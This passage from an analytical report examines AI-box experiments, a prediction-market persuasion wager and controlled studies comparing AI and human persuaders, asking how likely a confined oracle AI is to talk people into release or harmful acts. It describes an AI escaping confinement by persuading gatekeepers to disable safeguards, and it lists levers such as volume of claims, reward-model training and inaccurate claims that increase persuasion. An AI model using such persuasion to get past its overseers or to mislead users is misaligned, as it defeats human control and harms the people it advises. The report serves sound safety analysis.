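The anonymous gatekeeper was also asked how likely an oracle AI would be to win against the average person, which is almost exactly this report's question. The gatekeeper said 80% before the game and more than 99% after it. For an oracle playing against the gatekeeper personally, the estimate rose from 50% to more than 80%. Alexei's estimate for an oracle playing against himself rose from 99% to more than 99.9%.

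Both players said they had come close to giving in, which outsiders can't see. Alexei no longer took his failure to imagine an argument that would work on him as evidence that none existed. But how close they came is only their impression, and the game ended in refusal. Tuxedage suspected that his gatekeepers might be rationalising what they had paid for.

His own forecasts were worse. He gave himself a 90% chance of winning against Alexei and 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper. If those numbers had been right and the games independent, he would have lost both only 1.5% of the time. A persuader who has planned a conversation in detail knows how strong his material is but can easily misjudge the person who will hear it. Tuxedage said he had misread Alexei's personality, even though he knew him. We should be wary of very high estimates from players, including the figure of more than 99% for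 an oracle. That figure is also about release in a game, so it can't be applied to an act such as giving away one's savings.

### Why a small chance matters for confinement

One LessWrong commenter argued that Yudkowsky's losses hardly matter, because an AI doesn't need to win most of its games. If it has a 1% chance of talking its gatekeeper into releasing it, other safeguards can't make the confinement more than 99% secure, since the AI can talk the gatekeeper into disabling those too. Five games would be almost useless for detecting a chance that small, because there is a 95% chance that all five would end in refusal.

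The former gatekeeper replied that the floor applies only if the AI makes the attempt. Designers could make attempts rarer by punishing failed ones or rewarding cooperation. Suppose an AI values freedom at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. An attempt with a 1% chance of success is then worth 1 to it on average, so the AI will cooperate if it values cooperation at more than 1.

The first commenter answered that this changes the problem. Prisoners have tried to escape when failure meant death, because their conditions were so bad that a slim chance of escape was their best option. The former gatekeeper proposed making it fairly attractive for the AI to stay. That would work if the designers knew what the AI valued, but confinement is meant for systems whose goals nobody can be sure of.

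The floor also depends on how many people must agree. Yudkowsky's rules specify a single gatekeeper, though he suggested committees as a variant. If release required two people, each with an independent 1% chance of giving in, the risk would fall to one in ten thousand. That independence is doubtful, because an argument that works on one person may well work on a colleague. Some LessWrong readers thought that mutually suspicious gatekeepers would be much harder to persuade, while another thought that an AI could play them off against each other. Both seem plausible, and a committee whose members can't confer would lose much of its value.

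The security argument is sound. A single honest win refutes the claim that no human could ever persuade a resolved gatekeeper, and Datawitch makes a similar point. A safety engineer should take this seriously because the confinement has to hold every time. But the argument doesn't show how likely a typical person is to give in. A 1% success rate is a serious hole in a security system, even though the person at the keyboard refuses 99% of the time.

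### The prediction-market wager

In 2025, a LessWrong author ran a more public test on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on the answers to questions. The person who posts a question there also declares the result. Yudkowsky had suggested testing an AI's persuasiveness by having someone post a question and promise to answer NO unless an AI persuaded them to answer YES. The author, who writes Manifold's newsletter, let the site's users do the persuading instead, to set a human benchmark. He promised to try very hard to answer NO and allowed any method short of violence or other crimes.

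During the month allowed, a couple of hundred people traded on the question, and many of them argued with him, some for YES and some for NO. Early threats to give him bad ratings didn't work, and neither did bribes in Manifold's currency, of which he had plenty. Users then offered donations to charity, and he conceded that $10,000 in donations that nobody would otherwise have made would persuade him.

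One trader, Tony, sent the author long messages every day and eventually met him in person. Tony had a side bet on the result with his son, and the author counted this among the most persuasive parts of the campaign. In the final hours, several users pledged large donations, and the author answered YES. The donations came to about $4,000, and he guessed that about half would have gone to charity anyway.

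He later said that at the start he would probably have given the crowd a 20% chance of success. One success is a reason to raise that estimate, but not by much. If we treat his 20% as equivalent to one success in five earlier trials, another success makes it two in six, or 33%. He also gave the 20% figure after he knew the result, and people often misremember how confident they were.

A larger problem is that saying YES may not have been against his interests. The AI-box rules forbid real inducements, but this wager allowed them, and YES came with donations to causes he cared about. If someone had described that bargain to him in full beforehand, he might well have accepted it. An oracle confined to a text channel has no money to give. It could promise a payment, but it would have to make the promise believable or persuade somebody else to pay.

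We also can't find an average persuader's success rate by dividing the crowd's success by its size, because the attempts weren't independent. Hundreds of people could watch one another's failures and build on whatever seemed to work, and one of them met the target face to face. The traders who wanted NO were also pushing back, and a target talking privately with an oracle wouldn't have that help. The crowd may not have been a purely human benchmark either, since a reader thought Tony's messages looked partly machine-written, and the author had described them as partly "AI slop".

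Finally, the author both set the threshold and judged whether he had met it. He wanted to resist strongly, but thought the exercise would be pointless if nothing could persuade him. He could have turned off his notifications for a month and answered NO. A critic objected that a result someone could buy for $4,000 is weak evidence about persuasion in general, and that another person running the same test could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. The author agreed that he could have set a higher threshold, and mentioned that another Manifold user had run the same test after announcing that he would be much harder to persuade.

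The author concluded from the experience that current AI was not superhuman at persuasion. His wager can't support that conclusion, because no AI took part as a separate persuader to compare with the crowd. In reply to his critic, he proposed a better comparison. If an AI could get him to do the same thing for $30 of computing and a trinket posted to his door, he would count that as moderate evidence of superhuman ability.

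## How far AI exceeds human persuaders in text conversation

Unlike the box games and the Manifold wager, some early experiments compared AI persuaders with human ones, and their results were mixed. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and language models. But in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short debates with either a person or GPT-4. GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

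A later and much larger study, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and champion debaters. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They collected 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 targets between October 2025 and May 2026.

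### How the experiment worked

Three of the four studies measured opinions. A target first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100. The stances included keeping the monarchy, admitting more immigrants and raising the state pension age, and the wording of each included a drawback, such as the cost to taxpayers. Software then randomly assigned the target to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards the target rated the stance again.

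A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns. Targets could leave after the second turn, and they were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The two sides had to alternate messages. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until the target had replied.

The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, because earlier work had found this the most effective way to change opinions. The human persuaders came from very different backgrounds.

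| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Ordinary online workers with no preparation | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers (19) | A median of about 10,000 career conversations; a week to prepare | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Top tenth of a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
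| Elite debaters (56) | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Coached debaters (43) | The same debaters after 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Every group except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters also chose the ten stances, picking those they expected to argue best.

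The first four leads compare each group with an AI effect of 12.9 points, averaged over the three opinion studies. The lead over coached debaters comes from the second study alone, where the AI did slightly better. On a like-for-like basis, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

The first row matters most here because random laypeople are the closest to an average human persuader. They moved opinion by 4.7 points, about four times the effect of the American campaign advertisements described earlier, though views on pensions or museum exhibits are probably less settled than views on a presidential candidate. At full speed, AI moved opinion about 2.7 times as far as the laypeople did.

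AI stayed ahead of human persuaders when Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated its leads using the assumption about dropouts least favourable to AI. Dropouts could have created a false lead if the people who resisted AI had quit before giving their second rating. Between 3.5% and 5% of targets quit before giving that rating, and in the first two studies fewer quit the AI conversations than the human ones.

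### Coaching the humans

The researchers gave the returning debaters a tool built around the AI that had outperformed them, to see whether they could improve by studying it, as players of some board games have done with programs that beat them. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their past conversations had moved the target. They could also pick any moment in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written there.

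After eight hours of training, the human persuaders wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the improvement may have been due to chance. Longer training might have done more, but it probably wouldn't have let them match the AI, because the AI could write so much faster.

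### Slowing the AI down

In the first study, elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and started arriving in less than a second. This difference in throughput (the amount of text delivered in a given time) was so large that the researchers tested what would happen without it.

Delaying the replies was easy. For each message, the software drew a waiting time at random from a bell-shaped distribution around a target of 92 seconds. Controlling length was harder, because models that are told to write about 51 words often write more or fewer. The researchers therefore matched the average over the whole study and reset the instruction every day with a formula:

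target for the day = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring its final average back to 51. In practice the messages averaged 55 words, so the match was close.

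When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, and the confidence interval excludes a gap of more than about 1.7 points in either direction. The AI at full speed did 4.2 points better than the same kind of AI under these limits.

The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which of them mattered. A target who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest, and a 55-word reply gives them less to consider. An oracle's operator might want to limit the length of its answers without delaying them, but nobody knows how much of the 4.2 points that would remove.

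### The lead over an average person at equal speed

This question requires comparing an average person with an AI when both type on equal terms, but the researchers did not run that comparison directly. They tested random laypeople in the first study and the constrained AI in the second, so the gap between them has to be calculated from the results of both.

The constrained AI matched the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. Random laypeople moved it by 4.7 points, so the constrained AI's estimated lead over them is about 5 points. A second estimate takes the unconstrained AI's 8.2-point lead over laypeople and subtracts the 4.2 points lost to the constraint, which gives 4.0 points. The estimates differ because they use different averages for the unconstrained AI. Each figure used is also uncertain by a point or more. Comparing the two studies is reasonable because they used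 the same platform, stances and source of volunteers, but the result is much less secure than a lead measured within a single study.

On these figures, an AI limited to human throughput is roughly twice as persuasive as an average person and keeps about half the lead it has at full speed. Some of that remaining lead may still come from throughput. The limits were based on the debaters' pace, so if laypeople wrote shorter messages than debaters, the AI was still producing more text than they were.

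Preparation and motivation probably account for another part of the gap. The laypeople earned £12 an hour, learned the topic when they arrived and could win a £10 bonus for finishing in the top tenth. The tournament winners, who had practised and could win much more, did 2.5 points better. A layperson with a day to read about pensions and a good reason to win might therefore halve the gap. Fraudsters have both the preparation and the motivation that an average persuader in everyday life usually lacks.

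### Whether facts explain the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's advantage to information. An automated system extracted every checkable claim from the persuaders' messages. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of human persuaders and the versions of AI, the average number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 adds about as much persuasive effect as going from 10 to 20.

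The targets' ratings are consistent with this. The limits reduced ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much the target had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much, and targets rated the partner 7.5 points more human. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between humans and the AI at full speed.

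The evidence that claims cause the persuasion is still correlational. The researchers randomly assigned the limits on length and speed, so those limits did reduce the effect, but they never randomly assigned the number of claims. Shorter messages leave less room for facts, but also for examples, answers to objections and signs of effort, and the loss of any of these could have contributed to the reduction. The R² also describes a small number of group averages, which can fit closely even when claims and persuasion are only weakly related across individual conversations.

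The published numbers also include a result that the claims account doesn't predict. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, so they must have gone from roughly 3 claims to 4.6. The constrained AI made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won by perhaps 3 or 4 points, judging by how much it lost when its claims fell from 37 to 12. People who make fewer claims may choose them better or connect them more closely to what the target has just said. There is a hint of this in Hackenburg and colleagues' own analysis. With the constrained AI included, humans did 1.4 points better than an AI making the same number of claims, though the interval just includes zero.

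Accuracy appears to have mattered little. Some models were more accurate than the human groups and others much less accurate, but the count that tracks persuasion so closely includes both true and false claims. This is probably because a target in a short typed exchange has little time to check 37 claims and can't tell the false ones by their style. A long list of specific claims may also make the writer look well informed, even if the reader doesn't take in each one.

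The psychologist Tom Stafford draws a more hopeful lesson from the same result. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argues that if persuasion requires evidence, what people will accept depends on what a persuader can reasonably claim about reality. This is less reassuring because inaccurate models kept their advantage, and a deceptive oracle could supply as many plausible facts as an honest one. His argument also applies better to public questions, where rivals and journalists can correct a false claim later, than to private advice on a decision that the target will make within the hour.

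### The narrow range of human persuaders

Because an average can hide a few exceptional people, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader. None of the 318 estimates was above the AI's average of 13.9 points in the first two studies. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The estimates cover 275 people, since the coached debaters appear twice. Under the statistical model, a new person drawn from any of the groups had less than a one in a thousand chance of exceeding the AI.

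Most persuaders had only ten or twenty conversations, so their individual scores are noisy. The statistical method adjusts for this by pulling each score towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. The researchers therefore repeated the test without that adjustment. Three of the 318 scores were then significantly above the AI's at the usual 5% level. If everyone were only as good as the AI, chance alone would produce about 16.

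Human persuaders differed little, with a standard deviation between them, pooled across groups, of about 0.7 points. If laypeople average 4.7 points with that standard deviation, the best in a thousand would reach about 6.9 and the best in a million about 8. Someone who had measured only humans and guessed that a very good AI would match a one-in-a-million human would have been almost 5 points short of the 12.9 that AI achieved. Selected laypeople varied more, by about 2 points judging from the published probabilities, but even with that spread the best layperson in a thousand would reach only about 11.

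The extrapolation from differences between humans fails because AI gained its lead through writing speed, and people who vary in knowledge and tact all type at similar speeds. A future oracle might have other advantages in areas where humans barely differ, so it would be a mistake to treat the best human persuader as a ceiling. But these models had no demonstrated advantage over the best people when limited to human writing speed, where the AI's 9.7 points was about level with the best individual debater.

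### People who changed sides

Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% agreed with it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's odds of success were about 2.9 times those of the least successful human group and 1.8 times those of the most successful.

These ratios are more useful than points on an opinion scale for estimating the chance of an act, because agreeing or refusing is also a yes-or-no outcome. But they describe the AI at full speed, so they should be lower in a channel that limits throughput. They also measure a change of opinion, which requires no sacrifice from the target and may be as small as a move from 45 to 55 on the scale.

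AI's lead was larger among people who were less favourable at the start, at 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up. The obvious explanation is that people who already agree have little room to move. Still, initial disagreement didn't protect people from the AI in particular, which matters because anyone asked to act against their interests will begin by disagreeing. The lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points against 5.4. People consult an oracle about things they don't know, so they will often be in this more exposed group.

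### Giving up money

The fourth study measured donations instead of opinions. After talking for about ten minutes, each target could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier studies. It was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

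Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, and the professional canvassers raised them by 6.6. Each point is worth an average of one penny per person, so the AI brought in about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers did. These figures are from the paper's current version. The first version, from June 2026, gave 17.2 and 6.4 points, and Clark reports the resulting smaller lead of 10.8 points in issue 462 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*.

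Headlines have described the AI as about three times as effective as the canvassers. The lead in pence is the safer figure, because the ratio divides by the canvassers' effect, which may be close to zero, and that makes it unstable. In the June version, the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8 points.

Part of AI's lead came from larger gifts by people who would have given something anyway. The share of people who gave anything at all is more relevant here, because giving anything is the step from refusing to acting. On that measure, the June version reported a real but modest AI lead of 6 percentage points over the canvassers.

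Targets also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, including six that nobody had told it to use. These ratings don't explain how the AI persuaded people, because targets may have noticed real differences in technique or may have liked the AI better and rated it higher on everything.

The study included no random laypeople, so it doesn't measure AI's advantage over an average person in getting someone to give up money. That advantage may be larger than the one measured, because canvassers outdid laypeople by 2.2 points in changing opinions. The researchers also didn't slow the AI to a human pace, so nobody knows whether it would keep any of its lead in donations at that speed.

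### What was left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the targets back. The conversations had taken place a median of ten months earlier in the first two studies and five months earlier in the third. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 15% remained. The effects of human persuaders had also faded. People from the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on how much they donated.

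The follow-up wasn't part of the original registered plan, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't, but the drop in the effect is too large for either fact to explain away. Most of the change in people's opinions from a single conversation was temporary, whether an AI or a human led it.

This fading protects a target who can still cancel, such as someone who has promised monthly donations, but not one who has already transferred the money. It was also measured after a single exchange with no reminder, whereas someone may consult an oracle every day. The researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

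### Paid volunteers and unnamed partners

The targets had agreed to hold a conversation for about £12 an hour. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Stafford similarly points out that people outside a study are free to refuse the 14 minutes. These are strong reasons to doubt that chatbots will soon swing elections. They apply less to an oracle, because its users come to it with questions and read the answers, and a target who has agreed to a typed conversation has already given the persuader their attention.

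Linch rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, well below what these experiments suggest. This is largely because Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships, founding movements and influencing whole societies. Linch also gives the apparent lack of such effects in the world more weight than the experimental results. The experiments are the better guide to a single text conversation between strangers.

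Linch's other criticism is harder to answer. The donation study asked for fractions of a pound, and such decisions may not resemble larger ones. AppcoUK's earlier campaign raised about £36 per donor, at least 36 times the maximum donation in the experiment. The targets had also only just received the money, and many may have been glad to see it go to children in need, so by their own earlier judgement they may not have lost anything. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasiveness may differ when the stakes are higher.

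Trust could widen or narrow AI's lead. All the human persuaders were strangers to their targets, and the researchers caution that AI's lead may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. This caveat doesn't affect the comparison with an average stranger, but an oracle that had earned trust by giving good answers for months would have an advantage that none of the models in the experiment had.

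Finally, the targets didn't know what they were talking to, while the users of an oracle know it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself either as a person or as an AI. People argued back less when they believed it was an AI, and it persuaded them more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone else's mind, but see little point in arguing with a machine they don't expect to persuade. Arguing makes people produce reasons for their own view, which strengthens it.

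If this holds generally, Hackenburg and colleagues' design may have understated the effect of an AI that users know is an AI. However, the advantage shrank when participants had a reason to argue, such as being told that the AI could change its mind or being asked to persuade it. People who stand to lose their savings also have a reason to argue, whether with an AI or a human, so the advantage may be smaller for them too.

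## What makes an AI persuader stronger

The AI persuaders that beat debaters and canvassers were commercial models that were instructed to persuade but not specially trained for it. Nobody can test an oracle far more persuasive than these models, so an estimate of its success has to extrapolate from the factors that make current systems more persuasive. For each factor, the estimate should consider how steeply it increases persuasion and whether an oracle limited to text could still use it.

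### Model size

Larger language models do better at many tasks, so they might also persuade better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 models of very different sizes in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, and 25,982 people gave their opinions after reading one of these messages, a message by a human researcher, or nothing. The figures here come from the study's first version, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024).

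A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training:

extra points = 1.26 × ln(new size / old size)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points and a tenfold increase adds 2.9, however large the model already is. Each successive increase costs far more, so returns diminish quickly. The two leading commercial models of the time were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

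A logarithm never levels off, so this curve doesn't itself imply a ceiling. The argument for one comes from a further analysis of why size helped. Small models often wrote badly or drifted off topic. Once the researchers adjusted for whether messages were legible, on topic and on the assigned side, size no longer reliably predicted persuasion, and the best models already got full marks on that test. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, says a model that can write a solid 200-word argument gains little from being bigger. That is plausible for short messages, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a test on which every leading model gets full marks can't detect finer differences in skill.

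Results were similar for conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. Using ten times more computation in a model's initial training added 1.6 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). If that rate held, doubling a 10-point effect through initial training alone would take about two million times the computation.

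Size also predicted little among models that companies had refined by their own methods. Two equally large versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the slope predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. Someone who extrapolates from size alone could therefore miss the larger source of improvement.

### Training a model to persuade

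In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models specifically for persuasion. They first trained open models, which anyone can download and modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made the models only 0.3 points more persuasive, a difference that may be due to chance. A conversation can look very persuasive because the person was easy to persuade, in which case copying it would teach the model little.

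A reward model, which scores possible replies, worked better. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict from the conversation so far how far the target's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. Open models gained 2.3 points. One with only 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

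Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average, and in one of the two experiments they gained nothing. The researchers suggest that these models produce similar drafts, so the reward model has little to choose between. They also regard their method as a lower bound, because it compared only replies written under the same instructions. Both points make it hard to predict what a well-funded effort would achieve, but adding 2.3 points to a leading model's effect would be a mistake.

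### Instructions and strategies

Changing a model's instructions is easier than retraining it. The same experiments randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, including a basic request to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points, under the basic request, to 10.6. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the target's moral values, did worse than the basic request.

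Newer models don't all respond this way. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information instructions to seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall gain in persuasion. In the second experiment, GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side of an issue by 20 percentage points with a plain instruction, but by only 11 with the information instructions. An earlier OpenAI model had also done worse with them. Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok appeared to gain about 3 points each.

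Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers was almost unrelated to opinion change, while urging the target to take a concrete step, such as signing a petition, was strongly associated with it. This may be because a persuader is more likely to propose a petition to someone who is already changing their mind. The result for sources and numbers seems at odds with the link between claim counts and persuasion described earlier, although rating the use of explicit sources is different from counting claims. Supplying facts may simply be something some models do well, in which case a better persuader need not rely on it.

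Making a chatbot warmer has not reliably changed what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charity. The changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change what people gave.

### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive in the levers study also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o received the information instructions, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 percentage points. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 5 points but did not reliably increase persuasion.

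False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model under pressure to produce many claims may run out of true ones. Still, people are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The later comparison with debaters and canvassers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the target's sense that the persuader had lied.

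Forbidding an oracle to lie might not make it much worse at changing opinions. But most frauds require the target to believe something false about what they stand to lose, so the rule could make an oracle much less able to talk people into acts whose harm is hidden.

The combined effect of all the inputs is more useful for extrapolation than the effect of any single one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal data would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. Among people who started out opposed, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2. In these most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Using everything known in early 2025 thus gave an estimated effect about 1.7 times the average, a large improvement but far from control over what people think.

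### Knowing the target

In the levers experiments, personalisation made the model more persuasive by 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. The experiments tested three methods: giving the model the target's initial opinion and written reasons for it, training it on conversations labelled with details such as age and politics, and using a reward model that took all of this into account.

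Earlier debate results had suggested that personalisation has a much larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the model's odds of moving an opponent towards its side were 81% higher than a human debater's when it knew the opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Without those details, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion and deception, took this to mean that personalisation was crucial.

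That conclusion compares each version of GPT-4 with humans, but the relevant comparison is between the two versions. The original article reported a significant difference between them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* after discovering a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal details raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, with a 95% interval from −3% to +128%, which is compatible with both no benefit and a doubling of the odds. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the working paper that preceded the article, describes only 150 debates in each of the two AI conditions, so the much larger levers experiments deserve more weight.

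Results for donations are similarly inconsistent. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a persuader that misjudges its target can be less persuasive than if it hadn't personalised its appeal.

The gains may be small partly because a persuader can already adapt during a conversation. A target who writes "I worry about my mother's pension" has revealed something more useful than an age bracket. The studies also used limited personal data, nothing like ten years of someone's email. Knowing about a debt or a bereavement might help a fraudster far more than knowing a person's party helps a campaigner. The studies show that demographic targeting adds little to political argument, but they don't measure how much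 intimate knowledge would help a persuader who wants the target to act against their own interests.

### Longer and repeated contact

A conversation persuades more than a single message. In the levers experiments, chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more effective than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a conversation also lets the target raise objections and the persuader answer them.

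We don't know how much a second hour of conversation would add. The targets in these experiments could leave after two exchanges, and those who stayed longer may have been more open to persuasion from the start, so we can't tell from the transcripts how much length itself matters. To measure that, an experimenter would have to assign conversation lengths at random.

The effect of repetition is even less certain. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most existing studies use one-off situations, such as rating a single message. *Artificial Influence* points out that an AI never tires of talking and can return as often as suits its purpose, but doesn't measure how much this would help it persuade.

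The rate at which effects fade gives a rough idea of how repeated conversations add up. In the levers study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The effect just after a conversation would then build towards 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If the conversations were daily and 90% survived between them, the formula would give 100 points, the full length of the scale. Real people would surely stop moving long before that, because later conversations would repeat old arguments and the easily persuaded would have moved already. The total depends heavily on how much a tenth conversation adds after nine others, which nobody has measured.

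### Rehearsing the conversation

A stronger persuader might plan ahead as a chess program does. It would draft several messages, simulate both sides of the likely conversation for a few turns after each, and send the message that led to the best simulated result. The reward model described above scores each draft without simulating the conversation that would follow.

Parts of this idea predate today's models. In *Refine and Imitate* (2020), a chatbot learned from human demonstrations which of its drafts to send. It got donations more often than human persuaders had in an earlier dataset, and the donations were larger, but this comparison is weaker than a randomised test. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) describes a fuller version that searched ahead using a model of the target's beliefs and concerns. In the test, 126 people talked with this system and 119 with a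 simpler one. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, so the test could have missed a smaller but useful gain.

The main difficulty is simulating the target accurately. A simulation that predicts each reply well enough 80% of the time gets five in a row right only 33% of the time, if its errors are independent. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that language models given ordinary instructions to play the target did not reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation. They scored 64 for human likeness, against 80 for a human reference. A simulated target that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them by the rules of probability scored 81. Better simulation looks feasible, but nobody has shown that using this simulated target would make an AI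 more persuasive with real people.

Developers can also use simulated targets for training. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a persuader that was rewarded after each message according to how far the simulated target's belief had moved. It did much better than models that were only given instructions, and it still worked on simulated targets that were not used in training. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) also reports large gains from reward-based training, with small models in simulated settings based on records of people persuading one another. These results show that persuasion can be trained when success is easy to score. They don't yet show that the training works on humans, because the system may learn weaknesses of its simulator that people may not share.

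### Learning from real conversations

Real conversations avoid the simulator problem. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations, a small number for a commercial chatbot, since hundreds of millions of people use such systems every week. *Artificial Influence* suggests that an AI could adjust its approach using all its previous interactions, which would be more interactions than any human professional could have in a career.

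Records of how each conversation affected the person would help train a stronger persuader, but they are scarce. Chat logs don't usually show whether the user later changed their mind or moved their savings. Experiments do measure opinions before and after, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have withheld most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with outcomes could train persuasion models. A shopping assistant with access to purchase records, or a scam operation with access to payment records, would have such labels for actions as well as opinions.

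Nobody has published a curve relating the number of labelled conversations to the gain in persuasion. The one large test found a modest gain for open models and a small one for commercial models. The available results don't show whether a thousand times more data would add several points or almost nothing.

### What a text-only channel takes away

An oracle's operator can restrict what the system and its users can send each other, but the system may have acquired much of its persuasive skill before anyone asked it a question.

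| Input | Measured effect on opinion | In a restricted channel |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | About 1.6 points for ten times the training computation | Remains |
| Training to persuade | 2.3 points for open models, about 0.6 for commercial ones | Remains |
| Information instructions | From a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 9, depending on the model | Remains |
| Personal data | 0.4 points | Operator can withhold files; target may still reveal things |
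| Length and speed of replies | 4.2 points lost when AI wrote at a human pace | Operator can cap both |
| Repeated contact | Unknown | Operator can reset the system and limit sessions |
| Simulating replies | Unknown for current models with human targets | Remains |

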